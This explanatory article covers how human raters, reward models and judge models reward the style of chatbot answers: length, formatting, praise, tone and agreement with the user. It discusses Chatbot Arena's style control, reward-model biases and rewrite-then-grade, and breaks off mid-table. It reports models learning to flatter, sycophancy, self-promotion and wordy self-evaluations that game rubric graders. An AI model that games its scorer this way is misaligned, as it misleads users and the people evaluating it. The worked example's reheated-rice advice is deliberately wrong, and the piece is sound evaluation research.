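# Removing style and social content from AI answers before they are scored

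## What does it mean to take style out of an answer before scoring it?

Taking style out of an answer means arranging the scoring so that the answer gains nothing from being longer, prettier or more flattering than its rival. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, answer many questions that have no answer key, so comparing their answers requires a scorer. The scorer may be a human rater, a reward model trained on records of people's preferences to give any new answer a number, or a judge model, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers or pick the better of two. All three give credit for an answer's content, but also for length, formatting, praise and a friendly tone.

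Scores from people are mostly used to rank models. The best-known ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. AI companies also test unreleased models there under codenames, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so the votes can influence which versions reach the public.

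People often use judge models to select from more text than they could read themselves. For example, software that proposes scientific ideas produces far more than any laboratory could test, and a judge model may select the few that go forward. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* that rewording an idea without changing its scientific content could move it into or out of the selected group.

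A scorer's errors probably matter most in training. Arena noted in 2024 that developers optimize most language models against a judge model or reward model that approximates human preference. During training, the model writes answers, the scorer rates them, and the training procedure makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the scorer rates flattering answers too highly, the model learns to flatter. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that, beyond a certain point, further optimization against a learned reward model lowers the rating from a "gold" reward model, the experiment's stand-in for true quality. Models can also exploit rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an observation by He and colleagues that models wrote wordy evaluations of their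 own work to get credit from the grader.

### One question, two answers

Suppose someone leaves cooked rice on the stove overnight and asks a chatbot whether it will be safe to eat once reheated. Answer A reads, "No, because bacteria can multiply in rice left at room temperature overnight and leave toxins that reheating does not destroy. Throw it away."

Answer B is three times as long. It begins, "What a thoughtful question, and good for you for checking first!" Under the heading "Is it safe?" it continues, "Yes. Reheating the rice until it is steaming hot all the way through kills the bacteria, so it is safe to eat." Another heading, "How to reheat it", is followed by advice to add a splash of water, cover the bowl and stir halfway through. It ends, "This is a thorough and complete answer, so you can enjoy your rice with confidence."

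Answer A is correct. Britain's Food Standards Agency, in its *Safe Method* for rice, warns food businesses that bacteria in cooked rice left at room temperature may produce toxins that reheating will not remove. It tells them to throw away rice that staff have neither kept very hot nor chilled properly. *Heat-stable Toxins from Bacillus cereus and Staphylococcus aureus* (Chong, 2022), written for Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety, explains why. Cooking kills the living cells of *Bacillus cereus* but not its spores. The heat prompts those spores to germinate and kills the microbes that would have competed with them. The new cells multiply as the rice stands, and their toxins survive reheating.

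So Answer B's remark that heat kills the bacteria is partly true, which makes its false conclusion easy to believe. The user could not catch the mistake when eating the rice either, because contaminated rice looks, tastes and smells normal, according to the Western Australian health service (HealthyWA, *Safe cooling of cooked rice*).

A rater who has never heard of the toxins can judge little besides presentation, and Answer B looks more carefully written. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models to see how they handled this kind of conflict, and found a bias they call concerning.

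### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena asks for a choice between two answers because a large and varied crowd could hardly apply one grading scale consistently, as Chiang and colleagues explain. The share of such pairwise comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. Win rates are easy to read, but a model that has met mostly weak opponents will have an inflated one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for the strength of the opposition. It gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

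$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If $i$ is ahead by 0.4, then $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67 and the probability is 1/1.67, or about 60 percent. Only differences in strength affect the probability, so an analyst can set one competitor's strength to zero and measure the others from there. The analyst estimates the strengths with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the values under which the recorded votes are most probable.

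Arena's published scores look quite different; Claude Fable 5, for instance, is listed at 1506. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the site rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings. The rescaling is cosmetic, but a published score must be converted before it can be used in the formula above.

The regression uses only the record of which models were compared and which one won each vote. Suppose the data contain only two models, a terse one that usually writes like Answer A and an effusive one that usually writes like Answer B. If voters prefer the effusive model in 60 percent of comparisons, the fitted gap is about 0.4 in its favor. The gap would be the same whether voters had checked every fact and found that model more accurate or had just liked its headings.

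### Where style ends and substance begins

Substance is what an answer asserts, recommends or does, including its stated degree of certainty. Style is how the answer presents that substance, through its length, formatting, wording and tone. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the two as "what you say" and "how you say it". *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, gives a more usable test, in which a feature is style if a writer can change it without fundamentally changing the core meaning. The paper counts vocabulary, sentence length, the order of arguments and stock phrases as style.

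Hedges are hard to classify with this test. The Food Standards Agency's warning contains one uncertain statement (the bacteria "may" produce toxins) and one flat statement (reheating "will not" remove them). Changing "may" to "will" would make the sentence crisper, but it would lead readers to believe, wrongly, that every pot of rice left out becomes poisonous. The hedge is therefore both wording and content, and researchers have classified it both ways. Ji and colleagues list confidence as a component of style, and one of their supposedly style-only rewrites restates an idea with greater certainty. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) treats the calibration of uncertainty as part of "epistemic integrity", meaning staying grounded in truth, evidence and appropriate correction. Each choice makes some sense for its own material. A research proposal does not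 improve when its author sounds surer of it, since nobody has run the experiment yet. But someone deciding whether to eat the rice needs to know how sure the advice is, so certainty has to count as substance in answers of that kind.

Lists raise a different problem, because they can make an answer easier to use. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang count them as style, along with headers, bold type and length. The headings in Answer B are mostly decoration, but HealthyWA gives its steps for cooling rice as a bulleted list, which is easier to follow while cooking than a paragraph would be. Length is similar, since three extra sentences may be padding or three more things the cook needs to do. The Arena team concedes that choosing which features to treat as distortions is partly a matter of interpretation, and it has since expanded its list. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues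 added emoji and sentiment to the features under control. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead includes style among the qualities that a training rubric should cover, as long as factual correctness outweighs it.

Social content is the part of an answer that is about the relationship with the reader, such as greetings, praise, sympathy and thanks. It often has its own sentences, so it is easier to isolate than wording. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, describes a scheme that grades separate units of an answer and can mark down pleasantries or sign-offs. The scheme's criteria may concern what a unit does, but not the point it makes.

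Praise found in an answer may still be appropriate. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, separate praise, which evaluates the user or the user's work, from agreement and from emotional validation such as "I understand why you feel that way." They call praise excessive only when it exceeds what the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability warrant. It is reasonable to congratulate a child, but not a mathematics professor, on adding five and five. Likewise, "good for you for checking first" might suit a teenager cooking alone for the first time but would puzzle a restaurant chef.

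Answer B's description of itself as "thorough and complete" is self-promotion, which means statements within an answer that the answer is good. The description is phrased as a factual claim but contains no information about rice. Judge models can still reward self-promotion. *OPD Before RL* (2026), another paper on rubric-based training, reports high scores for responses that include claims of their own correctness.

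Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and it can occur in any tone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition of it as responses that align with a user's beliefs over the truth. Li, Barry and colleagues propose a stricter rule, so far tried on only 48 pilot items. The user must have expressed or implied a belief, preference or self-image, and the response must shift toward it. The shift must also degrade epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a correction the user needed. Under this rule, warmth and politeness alone do not count as sycophancy.

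By this rule, Answer B is wrong and flattering but not sycophantic, at least in reply to a neutral question, because the user has stated no belief to agree with. If the user had written "I'm sure it's fine if I heat it properly", the same answer would meet all the conditions. So would the answer without its compliments, "Yes, reheating makes it safe". An answer can therefore still be sycophantic after its social content is removed.

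### Four places to intervene

A scorer without style bias gives the same advice the same score however it is written. The rice pair can illustrate this if we add two more answers: the correct advice with praise, headings and self-promotion, and the wrong advice in two plain sentences. Each piece of advice should get the same score in both forms. Ji and colleagues measure something close to this, the change in a judge's score after a style-only rewrite. They add that a small change proves little by itself, since a judge that gave every idea the same score would also pass. They therefore also check whether the judge ranks stronger ideas above hollow or flawed ones, and whether a plain, strong idea beats a weak one in persuasive packaging. In the rice example, the correct advice should score higher than the wrong advice in all four possible pairings.

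One way to do this is normalization, which means altering answers so that their style and social content vary less. Its most direct form is rewrite-then-grade, in which one model rewrites every answer in a common style and the scorer sees only the rewrites. Answer B might become "Yes. Reheating the rice until it is steaming hot kills the bacteria and makes it safe to eat." The contradiction with Answer A is then hard to miss. The weakness of this method is that a rewriting model with better knowledge of food safety might correct the error, and Answer B would then get credit for advice it never contained. The procedure therefore needs a meaning check, which tests whether the rewrite kept the substance of the original.

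A more drastic method is to give the scorer only the answer's claims. For Answer B, these would be that reheating kills the bacteria, that the reheated rice is safe, and that adding a splash of water and stirring help. This removes praise, and it should also remove self-promotion, as long as the extraction step doesn't count "this answer is complete" as a claim about the subject. It also removes any order and emphasis that made the original easy to follow.

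Developers can also leave the text unchanged and adjust the scorer instead. A judge model's prompt can tell it not to give credit for what an answer says about itself, as in a regrading experiment in *OPD Before RL*. Ji and colleagues instead put a separately trained module in front of the judge. The module identifies the text's style, estimates how far it departs from neutral and tells the judge to discount it, without rewriting or scoring anything. Reward models usually don't take such instructions, so developers have to retrain them, for example on pairs in which the better answer is the plainer one. Developers can give guidelines to paid raters, but visitors to a public voting site apply whatever standards they like.

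The remaining approach is to adjust the scores afterwards, as Chatbot Arena does with style control. Voters see the original answers, including any headings and compliments. The analyst then adds measured differences in style, such as the difference in length, to the Bradley-Terry regression, which estimates each model's strength with those differences held equal. A vote for Answer B still counts as a win for the model that wrote it, and any correction appears only in that model's overall strength, which is estimated from many votes. Arena's style control can therefore be used to rank models, but not to decide which answer in a single pair is better. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without the adjustment.

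## How much do length, formatting, praise and tone change a score?

These corrections are worth making only if presentation changes scores enough to matter. To measure its effect, researchers usually change one feature of an answer's style, keep everything else as similar as they can, and see which version the scorer rates higher.

Voters can prefer the same answer for different reasons, however. In the rice example, one voter may pick Answer B because they like the tone of its pleasant opening. Another may wrongly judge it correct because the headings and confident wording make the advice look reliable. A third, who had already decided to eat the rice, may pick it because it agrees with them. Most experiments capture only one of these effects, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

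### Where models and people disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had reward models, judge models and people compare the same pairs of answers. They varied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, by which they mean language that validates the user's view and mirrors the user's wording. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer with more of the feature, and then rewrote that version with less of it. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

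The four reward models picked the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7 percent. The models picked the answer with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, and people in 20.9 percent. The models also picked the vaguer answer about 61 percent of the time, and more than half of their choices on vagueness went against the human majority. But people favored lists about as much as the models, which chose the list version in 89.5 percent of pairs.

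On sycophancy, the reward models picked the validating answer slightly less often than people did. The three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people split about evenly. The paper's sample rewrite praises the user's question as insightful and also agrees with the user, so this result mixes praise with agreement.

Across all five features, the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4 percent of pairs. Some of that is probably noise, because the human raters often disagreed with each other. Judging by the paper's agreement score, the three raters were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs, even after the researchers left out ties. Replacing one rater could have reversed many of those majorities. The gap in overall rates, 60 percent against 34, is harder to attribute to noise.

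The rewrites also change some of the substance. In the paper's example, the lengthened answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about the stress hormone cortisol. The prompt for making a vague answer specific asks for more depth, so choosing the vague version means rejecting real content. The prompt printed for removing list structure asks for the removal of agreeable language instead. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, the list result is less reliable than the others.

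The training data partly explains this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had picked that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent, only slightly above chance. On the test pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. A reward model can apparently make a slight preference in its training data much stronger.

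The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had more of the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length, which is well within the margin of error. It rose a little for lists (from 12.6 to 17.3 percent) and sycophancy (from 40.6 to 44.4 percent), although these changes could also be due to chance. Before retraining, the models had not favored either feature more than people did, so the extra training probably overcorrected.

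### When padding or a hedge decides which answer wins

Preferring a wrong answer to a right one is a more serious fault than preferring the longer of two good answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for this more serious fault, using questions with known answers. For school mathematics problems, it used a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a version of the correct one padded to nearly 480 words. A scorer without length bias would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one was padded.

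None of the five did. They also tried a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and computes the score from that. The researchers averaged the internal states for padded answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the difference to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for "padded". They then removed that direction from the state $h$ of every new answer before scoring it:

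$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The product $p \cdot h$ measures how far the state points in the "padded" direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove, with $\alpha = 1$ removing all of it. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
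|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not tell right from wrong when the solutions were equally long. Its 83.7 percent came from picking the longer text, and after the correction it was only guessing. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, instead penalize it. A correct solution loses between 7 and 25 points when padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one in 44 percent of cases. The correction recovered most of the loss for three of the four, but the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

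This seems to conflict with the 60 percent preference for longer answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The reward models in that study were trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data, and the questions came from Chatbot Arena, where a longer answer may well contain more. Even the newer models' rewards correlated with answer length on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, at about 0.27 to 0.47. So whether a reward model favors length may depend on the kind of question and what the extra words add.

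The same researchers tested hedges by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When they added this opening to correct answers, the share that outscored an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, yet on mathematics questions it scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one in fewer than 1 percent of cases, even though expressing doubt was appropriate. This is more serious than a preference about wording, because the certainty an answer expresses is part of its substance. Training a chatbot on such scores would reward it for leaving out its doubts.

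The correction reduced the average penalty for hedging to less than 2 points for the four newer models and turned it into a small bonus for DeBERTa. The corrected models still preferred direct answers in some cases. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B favored the direct version of a correct answer about 99 percent of the time before the correction. Afterward, it did so in 65 percent of cases where it could identify the correct answer by itself and in 34 percent of cases where it could not.

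Fein and colleagues had more mixed results with explicit labels such as "confidence: high". Removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which was already fairly well calibrated. At half strength, the correction left the second model's correlation at 0.35. A developer therefore has to tune the correction for each reward model. Applying several corrections at once reduced general performance slightly, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Correcting for the order of answer options reduced order bias in some models but not in others.

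Rewards also varied with how much an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. The researchers calculated how probable each answer was under ten language models, compared each model's figure with those of the others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. They roughly estimate that this resemblance explains about 1 percent of the variation in reward rankings on average, and up to 16 percent for some language models. They argue that removing a single direction cannot fix this, because familiar phrasing is mixed up with content.

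### Judge models in 2024 and 2026

The best-known evidence against judge models comes from *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). The study used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Each judge gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across four judges of that time, the competing models' style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The 0.999 probably exaggerates the influence of style, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also raise its style score.

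In a more direct experiment, they altered all of the top-scoring model's answers in one way and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13 percent. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent. The answers with a changed fact still contained plenty of correct material, but the difference is so large that tone must have affected the judge's scores far more than that fact did.

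More recent judges behave differently in some respects. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran tests from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, on two judge models from 2024 and five from 2026. The questions for the tone and padding tests came from mathematics and science. Each had two answers that reached the correct result, one of them clearer and more coherent. The tests then padded one answer with redundant sentences or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer that was originally clearer, in percent. (The tone test used fewer questions, on which the starting figures differ by at most two points.)

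| Judge model | Original pair | Clearer answer made emotional | Clearer answer padded | Other answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 71 | 95 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 38 | 95 | 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 18 | 75 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 42 | 85 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 38 | 85 | 97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 27 | 87 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 30 | 81 | 99 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. All five 2026 judges penalized it, despite an instruction in the prompt not to let length influence the verdict. The original benchmark padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding looked almost perfect. The bias against padding showed up once Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer as well.

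The emotional rewrites had the largest effect, and they hurt the rewritten answer. A cheerful tone did less damage than the others. The judges of 2026 kept their verdict a median 56 percent of the time when the clearer answer became cheerful, compared with 20 to 25 percent when it became sad, angry or fearful. Eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no explanation, reacted similarly. For a typical one, accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent when the clearer answer became emotional.

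Some of this may not be bias. One of the angry rewrites opens with a question about having to spell things out for the user, which few people would want from a mathematics tutor. The better answer was better only in clarity and coherence, and padding or an outburst can make an answer less clear and coherent. Lukassen and colleagues raise this objection to the tone test themselves. They also found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which we would expect if some rewrites changed more than the tone. They suggest having people judge the same rewrites, which would settle much of the question.

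Invented citations raise a similar difficulty. On 150 general questions, adding a fake reference to the better answer cut the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 67 to 31 percent, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave credit for fake references, as judges had in the benchmark's original study. Penalizing fake references is arguably sound, since a made-up source is a fault in the substance, but the experiment does not show whether the judges would treat a real source any better.

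None of these results shows that current judges mistake wrong answers for right ones. Another CALM test comes closer. It scrambles the reasoning of the better answer but leaves its final result intact. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the flaw in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, and the 2026 judges in 2 to 10. However, the test is easy, since some of the scrambled solutions involve unicorn horns and dragon scales. The tone and padding rewrites were not meant to praise the user or agree with anything, so they don't show whether the 2026 judges still favor answers that validate the user on questions of opinion.

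### Preferring agreement

The preference for agreement with the user is the hardest of these to correct, at least in reward models. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong one. With that sentence added, the reward models scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one in 24 percent (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63 percent (DeBERTa) of cases. An inability to identify the correct answer cannot explain the change, since each model had ranked it first without the suggestion.

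The linear correction failed here. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on the exam questions, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 50 to 36 percent. But on questions the reward model had got wrong by itself, it also reduced acceptance of correct suggestions from 83 to 37 percent. On mathematics, it increased agreement with wrong suggestions from 76 to 89 percent. A user's opinion is often a useful clue to the right answer, and the reward models seem to represent agreeing and being correct in much the same way, so removing one removes part of the other.

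People also like answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read one AI response, which either sided with the writer or agreed with the readers. Either verdict could come in a machine-like tone or in the tone of a close friend. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

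Participants rated the agreeing responses about 9 percent higher in quality in both experiments. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). Participants were also 13 percent more willing to use the agreeing model again for similar questions, and they trusted its competence and morals 6 to 9 percent more. After the live chats, those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends.

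Friendliness mattered less. It did not change how participants judged the conflict, and the paper reports effects of tone on moral trust and willingness to return, not on quality. Siding with the author also raised trust and willingness to return by less when the response was friendly. In this setting, then, people gave credit mainly for the verdict and only a little for the tone. The journal version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), published in *Science* under the same title, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to the technology news site The Decoder, neither a neutral tone nor a label saying the response came from an AI changed the outcome.

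These figures do not translate directly into votes on a site such as Chatbot Arena, because each participant saw one response instead of choosing between two. In the live experiment, the agreeing chatbot was compared with one instructed to find the user's behavior morally unacceptable. Part of the 9 percent difference may therefore come from dislike of being condemned, and the difference might have been smaller if the second chatbot had criticized users tactfully.

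The experiments also provide little evidence about misjudging correctness, since a family quarrel has no correct answer. Wu and Aji came closer to testing this in people by giving flawed answers to crowd workers and experts. But one observation from the 2025 paper suggests that users would have trouble noticing the problem, because participants described the agreeing chatbot with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

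## How does rewriting answers before grading work, and does it help?

A scorer can't give credit for praise or padding that it never sees, which is the idea behind rewrite-then-grade. If $N$ stands for the rewriting step and $S$ for the scorer, the score of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ changes from $S(q, a)$ to

$$\text{score} = S(q, N(a))$$

Whoever runs the evaluation first decides which features $N$ should remove. For the rice question, these might be praise, headings, self-promotion and repetition. Hedges should stay because they count as substance in this kind of advice.

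*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a paper on testing judge models, contains a rewriting prompt that could serve as a starting point. GPT-4o used it to polish both answers in each pair. The prompt allowed changes to word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, but not to facts, numbers, arguments or conclusions. A prompt for plain answers could keep the same lists of what may and may not change, and name a different target style. It would also have to allow deletions, because rewording a compliment doesn't remove it.

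The same model applies the same prompt to every answer, one at a time. If it saw both rice answers together, it might notice the contradiction and soften one of them. The result might be:

- $N(A)$: "No. Bacteria can multiply in rice left at room temperature overnight and leave toxins that reheating does not destroy. Throw the rice away."
- $N(B)$: "Yes. Reheating the rice until it is steaming hot all the way through kills the bacteria, so it is safe to eat. Add a splash of water, cover the bowl and stir halfway through."

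$N(B)$ is still dangerous advice, as it should be, since the scorer needs to see the mistake.

The meaning check must confirm that the rewrite keeps every claim in the original and adds none. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) looked for added claims, though for another purpose, in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*. They had three language models paraphrase peer reviews written by people, then asked GPT-4o whether the point of each new sentence followed from the original review. GPT-4o judged that 8 to 14 percent of the sentences, depending on the paraphrasing model, went at least partly beyond the original. In rewrite-then-grade, an answer with such a sentence would be rewritten again.

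The scorer then receives the question and the rewrites, without the originals or the names of the models. Grading the originals as well shows what difference the rewriting made. Suppose a judge model scores the original Answers A and B at 6 and 8 out of 10, but their rewrites at 8 and 3. Answer B probably scored higher at first because of its presentation. But the rewriting model could also have damaged Answer B's content, so the comparison is only as reliable as the check that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

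Testing $N$ does not require a scorer. If someone adds praise and headings to Answer A and the model rewrites that version too, the result should be almost identical to $N(A)$. Any difference is either style that $N$ failed to remove or content that it changed.

### How much to change

The table shows how four versions of $N$, from the lightest rewrite to the most drastic, might change Answer B.

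| Version of $N$ | Effect on Answer B |
|---|---|
| Delete social passages and self-promotion | The opening compliment and the claim to be "thorough and complete" disappear. The rest stays, including the headings. |
| Swap a few words | "Steaming hot" becomes "piping hot" and "kills" becomes "destroys". The praise and headings stay. |
| Paraphrase in full | "Yes, you can eat it. Heat the rice until it is steaming throughout, which kills the bacteria. Add a little water, cover the bowl and stir halfway." |
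| Reduce to standard statements | "Reheating rice until it is steaming hot kills the bacteria. The reheated rice is safe to eat. The method uses added water, a cover and stirring." |

Deletion leaves the remaining text unchanged, so the rewriting model has little chance to introduce errors. But social content and self-promotion sometimes share a sentence with substantive content. Answer B's last sentence praises the answer and also repeats that the rice is safe. Deleting it loses no information here, because the claim appears earlier, but in another answer such a sentence might be the only one that states the conclusion.

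Researchers swap words in a text to disguise which model wrote it, which matters when the judge is one of the models being compared. Swapping words doesn't remove any of the features that make Answer B attractive.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a paper on how judge models treat different languages, goes further than any of these. A model rewrites two short answers from a dataset in the style of a third response, so that they differ only in the words that carry the answer. For the rice question, the pair might be "Once reheated, the rice is safe" and "Once reheated, the rice is unsafe." The prompt also tells the model to check its work, for instance whether it invented a style that the third response did not have. This method leaves almost no room for style bias, but it also discards the reasons for each answer, so it only suits questions where only the verdict matters.

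### Two prompts for the same sentences

Zou and colleagues used both of the stronger methods, paraphrase and standard statements, on the same text. They wanted to know whether the point of a sentence in a peer review came from a person, a language model or both. A detector could get the right answer just by recognizing machine-like wording, so they had GPT-4o prepare two further versions of the test sentences.

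For the milder version, GPT-4o had to keep the whole criticism but remove the first person, abbreviations, formal openers, emphatic adjectives, the passive voice, hedges and informal punctuation, aiming for 12 to 25 words per sentence. For the stronger version, it reduced each sentence of the milder one to its core idea in 12 to 18 words, without recommendations, evaluations, comparisons or numbered references. For example, advice to add ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system at a time) would become a statement that the paper contains none.

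In the rice example, the milder prompt could keep "Throw it away". The stronger one would require a statement instead, such as "Rice left out overnight is unsafe to eat." Both prompts remove hedges, so neither would suit safety advice unchanged.

The researchers measured what the prompts removed. The figures below are for the test data they had built with GPT-4o and are percentages of sentences, except in the last row.

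| Feature | Original | Milder rewrite | Stronger rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "I" and "we" | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hedging | 23.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal linking words | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Passive verbs | 13.9 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Suggestions | not measured | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| Numbered references | not measured | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Average length in words | 22.5 | 21.7 | 18.7 |

GPT-4o did not fully follow the instructions. Suggestions remained in about one in six of the sentences that should have had none, and some of the passive voice returned in the stronger rewrite, so it is worth counting such features after a rewrite instead of trusting the prompt.

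Detectors did much worse on the rewrites. Zou and colleagues scored them with weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Their own detector scored 92 to 94 on the original sentences, 70 to 79 on the milder rewrites and 66 to 68 on the stronger ones. RACE, the best of the existing detectors they tried, scored 86 to 90 on the originals, 71 to 76 on the milder rewrites and 55 to 67 on the stronger ones.

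They conclude that the detectors had relied on surface cues. This probably explains much of the drop, especially after the milder rewrite, but the stronger prompt may also have removed real evidence. In their data, people referred to something concrete, such as a table, an equation or a cited work, in 23.4 percent of their points, compared with 4.3 percent for AI. A prompt that deletes numbered references removes some of that difference.

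The results also don't show whether rewriting makes grades fairer, because the detectors traced where ideas came from and didn't measure their quality. Zou and colleagues left the human-written reviews unchanged, so the test sentences didn't all share one style.

### Rewriting only one of the two answers

In a study of role-play, where a chatbot speaks as a fictional character, people made far fewer apparent mistakes after a rewrite. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a test for reward models from pairs of replies. The replies meant to win came from dialogue in novels, films and television scripts. Where the source data had no inferior reply to pair with them, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one.

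Annotators sometimes preferred the machine's reply to the human-written line from the book because the human line looked less polished. Ding and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 rephrase the human lines without changing their content. Disagreement with the intended labels fell from 14.2 to 2.8 percent.

This is a large drop, but the rewriting may have improved the human lines, for instance by making them more vivid, as well as giving both replies the same style. DeepSeek-V3.1, which did the rewriting, had the highest average of 13 models in the paper's own test of role-play writing. It rephrased only the replies that were supposed to win, so any improvement in them would look like better agreement with the labels. Rephrasing the losing replies as well would have reduced this problem. The paper gives no sample size for the two percentages.

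Style may also cause a more specific problem, because judge models can recognize their own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested whether disguising who wrote an answer makes judges fairer. Language models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and briefly explained each choice. Each model then judged its own answer against a rival's. The study focused on cases where the judge had been wrong and the rival right, so a judge that voted for itself was making an error. In these cases, recognizing an answer as its own and voting for it had a correlation of 0.63.

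The disguise was tiny. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made the five main judges more likely to pick the correct rival. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four additional judges, in percent:

| Judge | Picked the correct rival, before | After the swap | Recognized its own answer, before | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
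| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
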